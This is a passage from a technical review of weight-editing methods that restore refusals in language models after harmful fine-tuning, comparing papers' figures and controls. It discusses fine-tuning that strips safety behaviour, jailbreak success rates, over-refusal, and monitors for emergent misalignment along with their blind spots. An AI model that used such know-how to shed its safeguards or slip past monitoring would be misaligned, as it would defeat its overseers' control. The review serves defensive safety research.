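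The error makes the size of the repaired update depend on the size of V. The update (1, −0.5) has a similarity of 0.18 to its projection, so Safe LoRA would replace it with the projection. The true projection is (0.12, 0.16), but the fast formula gives (0.6, 0.8). If V were a hundred times smaller, the true projection would not change, but the fast formula would give (0.006, 0.008).

Real models are much closer to the second case. The eigenvalues of C add up to ‖V‖. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, they average 1 only if ‖V‖ is 4,096, which requires a typical entry of V to be about 1. The weights are typically a few hundredths, and chat training changes them by less than that. C must therefore shrink most directions of an update to almost nothing, though it may preserve or even amplify a few that chat training changed a lot. Safe LoRA probably comes close to deleting what the user trained in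 the matrices it selects.

The exact formula has the opposite fault. Llama-2-7B's adapted matrices are square, and for a square V the inverse of VᵀV exists only if V has an inverse too. In that case

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

so the exact projection leaves every update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that the exact version repaired a model trained on harmful examples almost as well as the fast one. Their calculation must have differed from the formula, perhaps because of rounding error or because it ignored V's small singular values.

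### Projecting an update or deleting it

If the projection leaves almost nothing, deleting the selected updates should work about as well. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares deletion with projection. Its method, SPLoRA, deletes the ten updates furthest from their projections, and a variant, SRLoRA, replaces the same updates with their projections. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, then a summarisation score (ROUGE).

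| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Projected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.2 / 21.9 | 25.3 / 31.0 | 6.7 / 31.1 | 6.9 / 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 / 22.7 | 22.5 / 30.9 | 6.2 / 30.5 | 5.7 / 31.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.6 / 26.4 | 23.5 / 35.4 | 9.1 / 36.9 | 8.9 / 37.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 9.3 / 23.6 | 70.5 / 32.6 | 29.7 / 33.3 | 25.6 / 34.3 |

Deletion matched or slightly outperformed projection on nearly every measure. The direction of V therefore seems to contribute little to the repair itself and to be useful mainly for choosing which updates to remove. Even that choice may depend less on V than it appears to, because SPLoRA ranks updates by their distance from the projection. If the projection is close to zero, this distance is nearly the size of the update, and SPLoRA would mostly delete the largest updates.

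Neither paper reports deleting the same number of updates at random, so the results don't show that the selected matrices are responsible for the harmful behaviour. Deleting more updates also did not steadily improve safety. Llama 2 failed to refuse 7.9% of harmful requests after 5 deletions, 6.9% after 10 and 8.6% after 20.

### Where Safe LoRA keeps the task and where it restores the old model

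Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and nothing else, then applied the projection to every adapted matrix. The repaired model failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests, the same share as the original. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, it scored 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original and 4.54 after the harmful training. The high score, which they present as a sign of preserved utility, is what one would expect if the projection had erased the adapter. Because the training included no useful task to preserve, this experiment can't show whether the projection repaired the fine-tuned model or completely undid the fine-tuning.

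On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmful training also raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85. The repair removed this improvement along with the harm, lowering the score to 5.05.

The summarisation experiment is more informative because the original Llama 2 did badly at the task. Training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and the 100 harmful examples raised its score from 34.0% to 50.7%, and the score was still 49.8% after the repair. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 3.0% to 45.5% with training and fell to 8.8% after the repair. The repair restored 86% of the lost safety and removed 5% of the task gain, so it did not simply move the whole model back towards the original.

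But the summarisation score does not measure how much of the adapter the repair left intact. In a further test, where half of the training examples were harmful, Hsu and colleagues projected 34 of the 64 matrices and the score still did not fall. Learning to write summaries in the expected form may need only a small part of the adapter, so a repair could undo much of the training without affecting this score.

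They also chose the number of matrices to project based on how much of the training data was harmful, using 7, 18 and 34 for training sets that were 10%, 30% and 50% harmful. An operator repairing someone else's model would not know that percentage. Their count of refusals is also crude, because the list of phrases used to identify refusals includes "Hello!".

Safe LoRA's results varied widely in later tests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that it reduced harmful responses from 21.4% to zero on Llama 2 7B but only from 25.5% to 11.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The loss on the fine-tuning task rose by 0.1 on both. When Yi and colleagues applied Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.6 to a model trained on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), harmful answers fell from 53.2% to 45.0% and accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2%. Undoing part of an adapter can evidently greatly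 reduce task accuracy well before it restores safety.

### A minimum-change correction

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the base and chat pair but replaces the all-or-nothing projection with a gradual one. It computes true projections from V for both sides of the update. P_L keeps the main output directions that chat training changed, and P_R keeps the main input directions. Each keeps only enough directions to cover 95% of V's squared size, because a full-rank V spans the whole space.

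The two projections split the update ΔW₀ into four blocks. One lies inside the chat-training directions on both sides, two lie inside on one side only, and one lies outside on both. CSULoRA then looks for the new update ΔW that minimises

½‖ΔW − ΔW₀‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖ΔW_b‖²

where the sum runs over the three blocks that are not fully inside. The first term keeps the new update close to the user's, and the second penalises what lies outside. Because the blocks are perpendicular, the solution treats each one separately. The fully inside block stays as it is, and every other block shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + λ_b).

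The penalties come from the update itself. If E_b is the squared size of a block, then

λ_b = E_b / (E_inside + 0.05 × E_total)

so an outside block shrinks more when it is large compared with the inside block. Suppose the squared sizes are 1 for the inside block, 1 for each mixed block and 7 for the outside block. The denominator is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The mixed blocks have a penalty of 0.67 and keep 60% of their length, while the outside block has a penalty of 4.67 and keeps 18%. No block can shrink below 1/21 of its length. Finally, an SVD reduces the result to the adapter's original rank, so the file keeps its format.

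Minimum change here means the smallest change for the given penalties, which may still be large. In the example, only 19% of the update's squared size remains. So CSULoRA can also undo much of the fine-tuning, though more evenly than Safe LoRA.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two newer models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They measured task performance with IFEval, which checks whether answers obey constraints such as a required format. The table gives their results and those of Hsu and colleagues as the shares defined above. A negative share of the task gain lost means the repaired model did better on the task than the fine-tuned one.

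| Method and source | Model | Lost safety restored (%) | Task gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 86 | 5 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 2 |
| | Gemma | 67 | 20 |
| Safe LoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | −3 | 22 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 97 | −8 |
| CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 102 | 40 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 102 | −17 |

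On Gemma 3, CSULoRA made the model slightly safer than the original and kept the whole task gain, which is good evidence of a selective repair. On Llama 3.2, it lost 40% of the gain. The paper's claim that it preserved "most of the utility gains" is true, but the Llama result fits a mixture of repairing the model and undoing the fine-tuning.

Safe LoRA's failure on Llama 3.2 may be due to its threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the software's default of 0.5 and did not search for a better value, though they noted that 0.35 selected very few matrices. SPLoRA did badly on both models in the same tests. It cut the share of harmful requests not refused from 60.6% to 52.3% on Llama 3.2 and raised it from 48.9% to 50.2% on Gemma 3.

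CSULoRA did much worse when a competing paper tested it. In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), attacks still succeeded 43.6% of the time after repair with CSULoRA, a reduction of only 19%, and 53.7% of the time with Safe LoRA. The paper's own method, NeWTral, reduced the rate to 10.5% and scored 87 on domain knowledge, compared with 68 for CSULoRA and 66 for Safe LoRA. Researchers have little reason to tune competing methods, so true performance probably lies between these figures and the original ones.

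Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models, counted refusals by searching for phrases, and did not check whether the answers were harmful. They also describe the subspace taken from V as only a proxy for safety, which may be noisy or mixed with other things the model learned. A useful extra baseline would be to multiply the whole adapter by one constant, chosen to match CSULoRA's safety, and compare the task scores. This would test whether V contributes anything beyond uniform shrinking.

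### Antidote: deleting weights without a reference model

Antidote assumes that fine-tuning creates harmful parameters and that removing them will repair the model, regardless of how they arose. To find them, Huang and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on about 2,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They score each weight w by |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the size of the activation that the weight multiplies, averaged over the examples. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, so it ranks above a weight of −1 with an input of size 1, which scores 1. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero.

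The score, called Wanda, comes from model compression, where engineers delete the *lowest*-scoring weights because the model can do without them. A weight that scores high on harmful text is active there, but it may be just as active on ordinary text, and Antidote does not subtract the score on harmless examples.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 20% harmful examples in the data. The edit lowered the share of unsafe answers from 79.4% to 64.6% and classification accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4%. The reduction in unsafe answers was larger on Gemma 7B, from 80.9% to 59.4%, but more than half of each model's answers were still unsafe.

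The high accuracy is weak evidence that the fine-tuning survived, because the model reached 92.2% after training on only 100 examples. The mathematics benchmark GSM8K is a better test. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on it to 21.9%, and Antidote reduced it to 16.1% while lowering unsafe answers from 77.8% to 65.3%. The paper doesn't give scores from before the fine-tuning, but a model trained at a learning rate too small to learn much had 4.3% accuracy and 52.8% unsafe answers. Relative to that model, Antidote restored half of the lost safety and removed a third of the task gain, which is only slightly better than moving the fine-tuned model part of the way back.

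Huang and colleagues report no control with random pruning. Two of their experiments come close to one, and neither supports the idea that some parameters are specifically harmful. When they chose which weights to prune using only harmless examples from the fine-tuning task, the average share of unsafe answers was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% when they used harmful examples. Undefended models in the main experiment averaged about 79% at the same levels of contamination, so pruning with harmless examples seems to have given roughly nine tenths of the reduction that pruning with harmful examples did. When they ignored activations and pruned the largest weights, the figure was 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples.

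*Panacea* (2025) supplies something closer to a random control. Adding purely random noise to all the weights of a fine-tuned model also reduced its harmful answers, but at a heavy cost in task accuracy. General damage can therefore pass for a repair, as it did in the toxicity experiments. The sweep over Antidote's strength shows a similar trade-off. Deleting 1% of the weights left 73.6% unsafe answers and 95.0% accuracy, while deleting 25% left 57.0% and 80.1%. (The main result appears in this sweep under a deletion rate of 10%, although the paper gives the default as 20%.)

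Huang and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal activations on safety data had drifted from the original model's, and found that pruning reduced the drift. They take this as a sign that the edit recovered the model's earlier safety training, but partly undoing the fine-tuning would also reduce the drift.

Antidote's clearest advantage is its stability across learning rates. As the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the share of unsafe answers rose from 65.6% to 68.8% under Antidote and from 59.0% to 78.5% under LDIFS, a defence that restrains the model during fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also emphasises this advantage.

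### NLSR: copying weights from a safer model

NLSR (Neuron-Level Safety Realignment) starts with two adapters that the provider trains before any user is involved. One, W₀, comes from ordinary supervised training on safe answers. The other, W_a, comes from further preference training, such as DPO, and is safer. Yi and colleagues then continue in the same direction without more training:

W_e = (1 + β)W_a − βW₀

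With the paper's setting of β = 0.9, a weight that moved from 0.2 to 0.3 during preference training becomes 1.9 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.39. In tests, the extrapolated model refused nearly all harmful requests, and its general ability changed little.

To choose which entries to copy, the method runs the reference model on safety examples and applies SVD to each matrix's outputs. It keeps the strongest output directions, projects the matrix onto them, and marks the entries that are largest after the projection, 20% by default. The paper calls these entries safety-critical neurons, but they are positions in the adapter's matrices, not MLP neurons.

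NLSR then compares the marked entries of the user's adapter with those of the reference, layer by layer. It randomly selects layers to patch, with a higher probability for layers whose entries are less similar. In each patched layer, it replaces the user's values at the marked positions with the reference values and leaves the rest of the user's adapter unchanged.

NLSR did much better than Safe LoRA on Llama 3 8B when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe answers, then task accuracy.

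| Task | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.6 / 94.8 | 52.1 / 94.0 | 20.4 / 95.2 |
| News topics | 55.7 / 88.8 | 48.5 / 75.7 | 19.7 / 87.8 |
| Mathematics | 53.2 / 51.0 | 45.0 / 27.2 | 15.4 / 55.6 |

These scores are evidence that the repair did not undo all of the fine-tuning. Safe LoRA's results show that damaging the adapter can halve accuracy in mathematics, yet accuracy rose under NLSR. The evidence would be stronger if these comparisons included each model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

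Yi and colleagues also ran the random control that the Antidote paper lacks. Copying randomly chosen positions from the reference reduced unsafe answers on the sentiment task from 56.6% to 46.1%, and copying the selected positions reduced them to 20.4%. Random copying therefore achieved 29% of the reduction that selective copying did. They suggest that some of the random positions were safety-critical by chance, but copying any values from a safer model also undoes some of the user's training. Selecting positions clearly helps, but the selected entries are unusually large, so copying them probably changes the model more than copying the same number of random ones.

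Two other selection methods, Wanda and SNIP, reached 31.4% and 30.1%. Yi and colleagues found that the positions chosen by different methods overlap by more than 0.6, so these results are only limited evidence that the exact positions matter.

Much of NLSR's success comes from the reference model. Unsafe answers on the mathematics task fell to 25.1% with the extrapolation, but only to 41.5% without it. (That experiment gives higher figures than the main table for what seem to be the same settings.) When the provider had used only supervised training, with no preference stage, NLSR lowered unsafe answers on the sentiment task only from 53.3% to 46.6%. So a successful repair with NLSR need not mean that the edit found and removed the damage done by the user's data. The edit may have added safety that the original model lacked.

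### Projection compared with replaying safety data

A provider who controls the fine-tuning can also prevent the damage by mixing safety examples into the user's data, which is known as replay. Replay is a training method, but it provides a baseline for judging weight edits. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared replay with weight editing on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained each model on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples per task.

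Replay adds the same 500 examples to each task, 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look harmful. One version trains the model on suitable answers to them, another trains it to reproduce the original model's outputs on them, and a third does both. Safe LoRA needs no such data and was applied to the adapters from ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three task orders. A classifier judged whether answers were harmful, and over-refusal was measured on 500 difficult OR-Bench prompts.

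| Method | Mistral: harmful answers (%) | Mistral: over-refusal (%) | Llama: harmful answers (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Replay: suitable answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Replay: original outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Replay: both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 72.4 | – | 20.3 | 43.7 |

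On Llama, Safe LoRA reversed 55% of the rise in harmful answers and 53% of the fall in over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but a simpler description is that the model went about halfway back to its original state. If the edit had removed only harmful parameters, there would be no obvious reason for the model to start refusing harmless requests again, though refusals of harmful and harmless requests may share parameters.

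The results on Mistral also suggest that Safe LoRA reduces harmful answers by undoing the fine-tuning. In one task order, between 72.9% and 77.5% of answers were harmful at thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A threshold of 1.0, which projects every matrix, reduced this to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. Task scores would show whether the model also lost what it learned from fine-tuning, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure them for Safe LoRA.

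Replay preserved task performance almost perfectly. Mistral's score for writing code rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1, with or without replay. Replay's main drawback is over-refusal, which depends on the mix of examples. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, over-refusal on Mistral fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. Much less safety data may be enough to repair a model that is already damaged, since *SLDR* (2026) describes a method that retrains such a model on a single carefully chosen safety example.

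The comparison is unfair because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not tune Safe LoRA's threshold for each model, and because they trained each later adapter on top of an unrepaired predecessor. They also list as limitations the small number of models and tasks, the reliance on automated judges and the absence of adaptive attacks. Regardless of tuning, even a perfect restoration of the original Mistral would leave it unsafe, because the original already answered about half of the harmful requests. Making such a model safe requires a source of safety other than its own earlier weights.

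## Weight arithmetic with pairs of models trained to differ

When a model's own earlier weights lack what an edit needs, an editor can train one or two copies of the model and apply a weight difference to the deployed model. This avoids fine-tuning only in the looser sense, since the copies are still trained. The main difficulty is that the difference contains everything the copies learned, not just the intended behaviour.

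### Task arithmetic

The basic operation comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and call the result a task vector:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

They then add λτ to a model's weights, choosing the number λ on validation data. Setting λ = 1 turns the original model into the fine-tuned one, while a negative λ makes the model worse at the task. An editor can also add the vectors for several tasks. Adding two image-classification vectors to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. Most of these vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, which may be why they interfered so little.

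To reduce toxicity, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They scored 1,000 outputs with the Detoxify classifier and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
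| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction cut toxic outputs from 48 to 8. The last row shows another broken model with a perfect toxicity score.

The random vector shows that a change of this size does not reduce toxicity by itself, but a random direction is again a weak control. Subtracting the vector derived from toxic comments also moves the model away from their topic and style. A vector derived from non-toxic comments on the same sites would have been a stronger control.

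A later test on Llama-2-7B suggests that this extra content matters. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, report that subtracting a toxic task vector lowered toxicity from 51.4% to 17.3% on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 79.1% to 73.1% on ToxiGen. The average score on four ability tests also fell, from 35.9 to 31.5. They then removed from the toxic vector whatever it shared with seven unrelated fine-tunes, including models trained on physics and on Roman history. Subtracting the remainder lowered toxicity to 5.9% on RealToxicityPrompts and 32.1% on ToxiGen, and left the ability scores above 34. Using more unrelated models reduced the damage to other abilities.

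To find the part that the weight differences share, Damirchi and colleagues project onto the output directions of each difference in turn and keep the directions that stay almost unchanged. With full-rank square matrices, this method would count every direction as shared, as would the exact projection in Safe LoRA. It therefore needs low-rank differences or a cut-off for weak directions.

### Cancelling what two fine-tunes share

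In 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed a simpler remedy, contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy of the model towards a behaviour and another copy towards its opposite, and take the difference:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting one should weaken it. The model itself generates the training data by answering a set of simple questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to show the opposite. Fierro and Roger remove the instructions before training, so each copy has to learn the trait or its opposite as its default.

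To see what the subtraction does, split each fine-tune into a shared change c and a change specific to the behaviour:

θ₊ = θ₀ + c + b₊

θ₋ = θ₀ + c + b₋

w = b₊ − b₋

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels the starting weights θ₀ and the shared change c. The shared change is whatever both models learn from their data sets, such as the topics of the questions and the format of the answers. A task vector from one fine-tune would be c + b₊.

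If the data sets also differ in something else, each fine-tune contains a further change, e₊ or e₋, and

w = (b₊ − b₋) + (e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the weights have just three coordinates, for sycophancy, answer format and answer length. Training on sycophantic answers changes them by (3, 4, 2), and training on the opposite answers changes them by (−2, 4, −1). The difference is w = (5, 0, 3). The format change cancels, but the sycophantic answers happened to be longer, so subtracting w makes the model's answers both less sycophantic and shorter. Because the arithmetic cannot separate these two effects, an editor has to match the two sets of answers for length, tone and accuracy before training.

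Even with perfectly matched data, the cancellation is exact only for the first training step. Both copies start from the same weights, so the shared part of the data gives them the same gradient and the same weight change. After that step the copies differ, so the shared data affect each one slightly differently. Training both copies only briefly from the same starting point keeps this error small.

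Fierro and Roger use LoRA because they found that it worked better than full fine-tuning for monitoring, which is another use of w. With adapters, one has to subtract the products BA, not B and A separately. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with B = 2 and A = 3 in one adapter and B = 1 and A = 1 in the other, the correct difference would be 6 − 1 = 5. Subtracting B and A separately and then multiplying would give 1 × 2 = 2. The correct difference of two rank-r adapters has rank up to 2r, and adding it to the model's weights gives a standard checkpoint.

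In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) measured how much the subtraction itself contributes. They trained one adapter on about 18,000 synthetic documents based on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They trained another on documents produced by a nearly identical process from a handbook about careful work, which has no content about values. The second adapter is a control rather than an opposite, so subtracting it from the first should keep the values and remove the side effects of training on synthetic text.

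On Qwen3.5-4B, the control adapter made the model easier to jailbreak, as harmless fine-tuning often does. Training on the constitution raised the defence success rate against attacks that escalate over several turns by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the control adapter increased this gain to about 30 points. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

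This is good evidence that subtraction helps, but the gain has two possible explanations. Subtracting the control adapter may have cancelled a loss of safety inside the constitution adapter, as intended. But subtracting any change that makes a model more compliant also pushes it towards refusal, even if the other adapter never contained that change. Subtracting the control adapter alone from the original model would show how much of the gain comes from this second effect. At the standard strength, the difference raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, whereas the control adapter lowered them, which fits either explanation. The difference also reduced coding and tool-use scores, but barely changed those for general knowledge and mathematics.

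### Sycophancy, and comparisons with other methods

Fierro and Roger tested w for sycophancy on questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier work on steering. They compared it with persona vectors, which are activation steering vectors for character traits. Activation steering had surprisingly little effect on these questions, and weight steering worked better. The gap was largest for the content of the answers. Activation steering tended to change the tone more than the content, and a model can drop the flattery and still endorse the user's mistake.

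In another experiment, a model became sycophantic as a side effect of being fine-tuned to find greatest common divisors. In every training example, the user suggested the correct answer, so the model could get it right either by calculating or by agreeing. In the test, the user's suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again counteracted the sycophancy better than activation steering did.

They also steered models towards "evil" behaviour to test how far the directions generalise. Weight steering carried over to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions better than activation steering did. When the models reasoned before answering, activation steering produced final answers that contradicted the reasoning more often than weight steering did.

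The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is closer. In one setting, a model learned from school mathematics problems never to refuse, and the only safety data available were some extremely harmful requests. Weight steering restored refusals on harmful questions phrased like school mathematics problems, while activation steering with the same safety data did not. But mixing the safety data into the fine-tuning also generalised surprisingly far. A developer who still controls the training may therefore gain little from the arithmetic, which is more useful for a model that has already been trained.

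Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so w may damage abilities they did not measure. They also tried only one method of activation steering and only simple, controlled tasks. But they did little to optimise weight steering, and regard their results as a lower bound on what it can do.

I doubt that the advantage comes mainly from changing weights instead of activations. The persona vectors were averages, while w came from gradient training and affected many layers. When Xu and colleagues trained weight updates and steering vectors at the same layer, the two behaved much alike. Lowet and Kurzeja provide similar evidence. They also trained steering vectors on their two sets of documents, with a strength that varied from token to token, and subtracted the control in the same way. Against the escalating attacks, these steering vectors and the adapters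 were both more than three times as effective as a refusal direction computed from averages. However, the trained steering vectors beat the refusal direction on these attacks only at strengths that caused more over-refusal, so the adapters had an advantage once over-refusal was taken into account.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a reason to expect the effects of activation hooks and weight changes to differ somewhat. A hook after a block changes the whole residual stream, while a weight change in the block alters only what the block adds to it. Each can therefore produce changes that the other cannot, and in the paper's experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone.

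### Using the difference to monitor training

A direction in weight space can also serve as a warning sign. Fierro and Roger compare w with the weight change τ from some other fine-tune, using the cosine similarity

cos(τ, w) = τ·w / (‖τ‖‖w‖)

A high similarity to an "evil" direction suggests that the training is making the model worse. This was tested on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. With a few exceptions, the similarity separated models fine-tuned on such data from those fine-tuned on control data. The method's advantage is that it doesn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaves.

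They are cautious about its practical use. A developer can do little with a single number that may be unreliable. The direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise, since people chose the examples. It would also miss a model whose bad behaviour comes from flexible reasoning at run time rather than from a disposition that training has strengthened.

How well the method works probably depends on how one obtains the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the direction in which a measure of misalignment rises fastest at the original weights. The weight changes of three broadly misaligned models had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this direction. Those values are hundreds of times the value expected for random directions in 10¹⁰ dimensions (about 0.00001), but a first training step on harmless chat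 had an even higher cosine, so the measure could not distinguish harmful from harmless training. The result doesn't refute contrastive directions, which come from completed fine-tunes, but it shows that a cosine can't be interpreted without a comparison with harmless training.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activations instead. They tracked how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along seven activation directions during fine-tuning. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. They too found that harmless training can move a model a long way, so the total distance was not enough to distinguish it from dangerous training, but the pattern across all seven directions was.

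A monitor might also detect the training method instead of the harm. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) includes a useful check for this. It compares adapters trained against harmlessness with adapters trained against helpfulness, using DPO and the same settings for both.

### Adding back a safety vector

RESTA applies task arithmetic to models that have lost their safety in fine-tuning. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treat the user's model as an ideal fine-tuned model that has moved a distance λ against a safety vector δ:

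θ_user = θ_ideal − λδ

Adding γδ leaves an error of (λ − γ)δ, which is zero if γ happens to equal λ. They used γ = 0.5 throughout.

They computed δ by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the chat model and subtracting its weights from the original's. They didn't use the difference between a base model and its chat version, as Safe LoRA does, because that difference mixes safety with helpfulness. They also tested DARE, which sets a random 30% of the user's weight changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7 to keep the average change the same.

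Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on five kinds of data: Chinese instructions, Hindi instructions, English instructions, programming, and mathematics. Before fine-tuning, 2.2% of the model's answers to the paper's own set of 550 harmful questions were unsafe. The table gives averages over the five kinds of data. The last column is the total loss across the five task scores as a share of the total gain from fine-tuning, calculated without DARE.

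| Fine-tuning | Unsafe answers after it (%) | With RESTA | With RESTA and DARE | Task gain lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 33.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 19 |
| All weights | 22.2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 1 |

After full fine-tuning, RESTA restored 87% of the lost safety with almost no loss in task performance, which would be hard to explain if it merely undid the training. After LoRA, it restored 65%. The vector was made from examples in the question set used for this test, but it also worked on three other sets. For each type of fine-tuning, one vector was enough for all five kinds of training data.

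In the algebra above, though, δ is a negated task vector. It is the untouched chat model minus the unsafe copy, so the subtraction doesn't cancel the other things the unsafe copy learned. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LSSF* that this extra content suppresses general ability, and they keep only a low-rank part of the vector.

To choose which part of δ to add, the method runs the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, applies SVD to each matrix's normalised outputs, and keeps the strongest output directions. It then projects δ onto these directions and adds the result to the user's model. The number of directions kept varies by matrix and is set by an entropy threshold. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total squared singular values, the method keeps adding directions until their sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ passes a set fraction of the sum over all directions.

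This rule keeps more directions than one might expect. If three directions have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, their entropy terms are 0.18, 0.23 and 0.23. The first direction has 80% of the squared size but only 28% of the entropy. The first two together have 64% of the entropy, so a threshold of 80% would keep all three.

The table compares the two methods in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Each cell gives the task score, then the percentage of harmful questions refused. Training used LoRA for the first two tasks and full fine-tuning for the third.

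| Task | Model | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Qwen2.5 7B | 91 / 19 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 93 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 86 / 12 | 69 / 72 | 85 / 100 |
| Question topics | Qwen2.5 7B | 68 / 12 | 63 / 81 | 68 / 99 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 / 12 | 25 / 62 | 64 / 99 |
| Medical answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 44 / 15 | 34 / 95 | 42 / 95 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 12 | 18 / 97 | 42 / 99 |

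On news topics with Qwen, the two methods are equally good. On Llama, RESTA did serious damage to every task, and LSSF almost none.

In a more direct test of the projection, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 98%. The training also cut its score for following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0 and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the projected part of the same weight change to the original model, it refused as often as the fine-tuned model, and both scores stayed at their original levels. So the projection discards whatever lowered the scores while keeping what produces refusals.

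It is less clear whether the directions the method keeps are specific to safety. They are the strongest output directions on harmful requests, and the method does not subtract those that are equally strong on ordinary text. A comparison with a random subspace of the same rank would be useful, as would a test of over-refusal.

LSSF can also multiply the strongest directions by a weight. The formula applies this weight twice, so a weight of 2.5 multiplies the top direction by 6.25. Safety levelled off at about that weight in one experiment with a low entropy threshold. At that setting, the method amplifies part of the safety vector as well as filtering it.

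### A patch trained on many damaged models

A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models does not know which λ to use. One customer may train for a few steps on harmless data and another for many on harmful data, so a vector added at a fixed strength will be too strong for the first or too weak for the second. Li, He and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TRACE* by varying RESTA's strength on two Llama models. Increasing the strength raised the share of safe answers from a maliciously trained model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but lowered the score of a harmless summarisation model from 50.4% to 6.3%.

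TRACE trains a low-rank safety patch instead of computing one by subtraction. The provider simulates a fine-tuning run that gradually damages the model's safety while also teaching it ordinary tasks. After each step, the provider trains the patch, which is kept separate from the model, to restore refusals in the model's current state without harming its performance on those tasks. At the end, the provider discards the damaged model and adds the patch unchanged to every customer's model.

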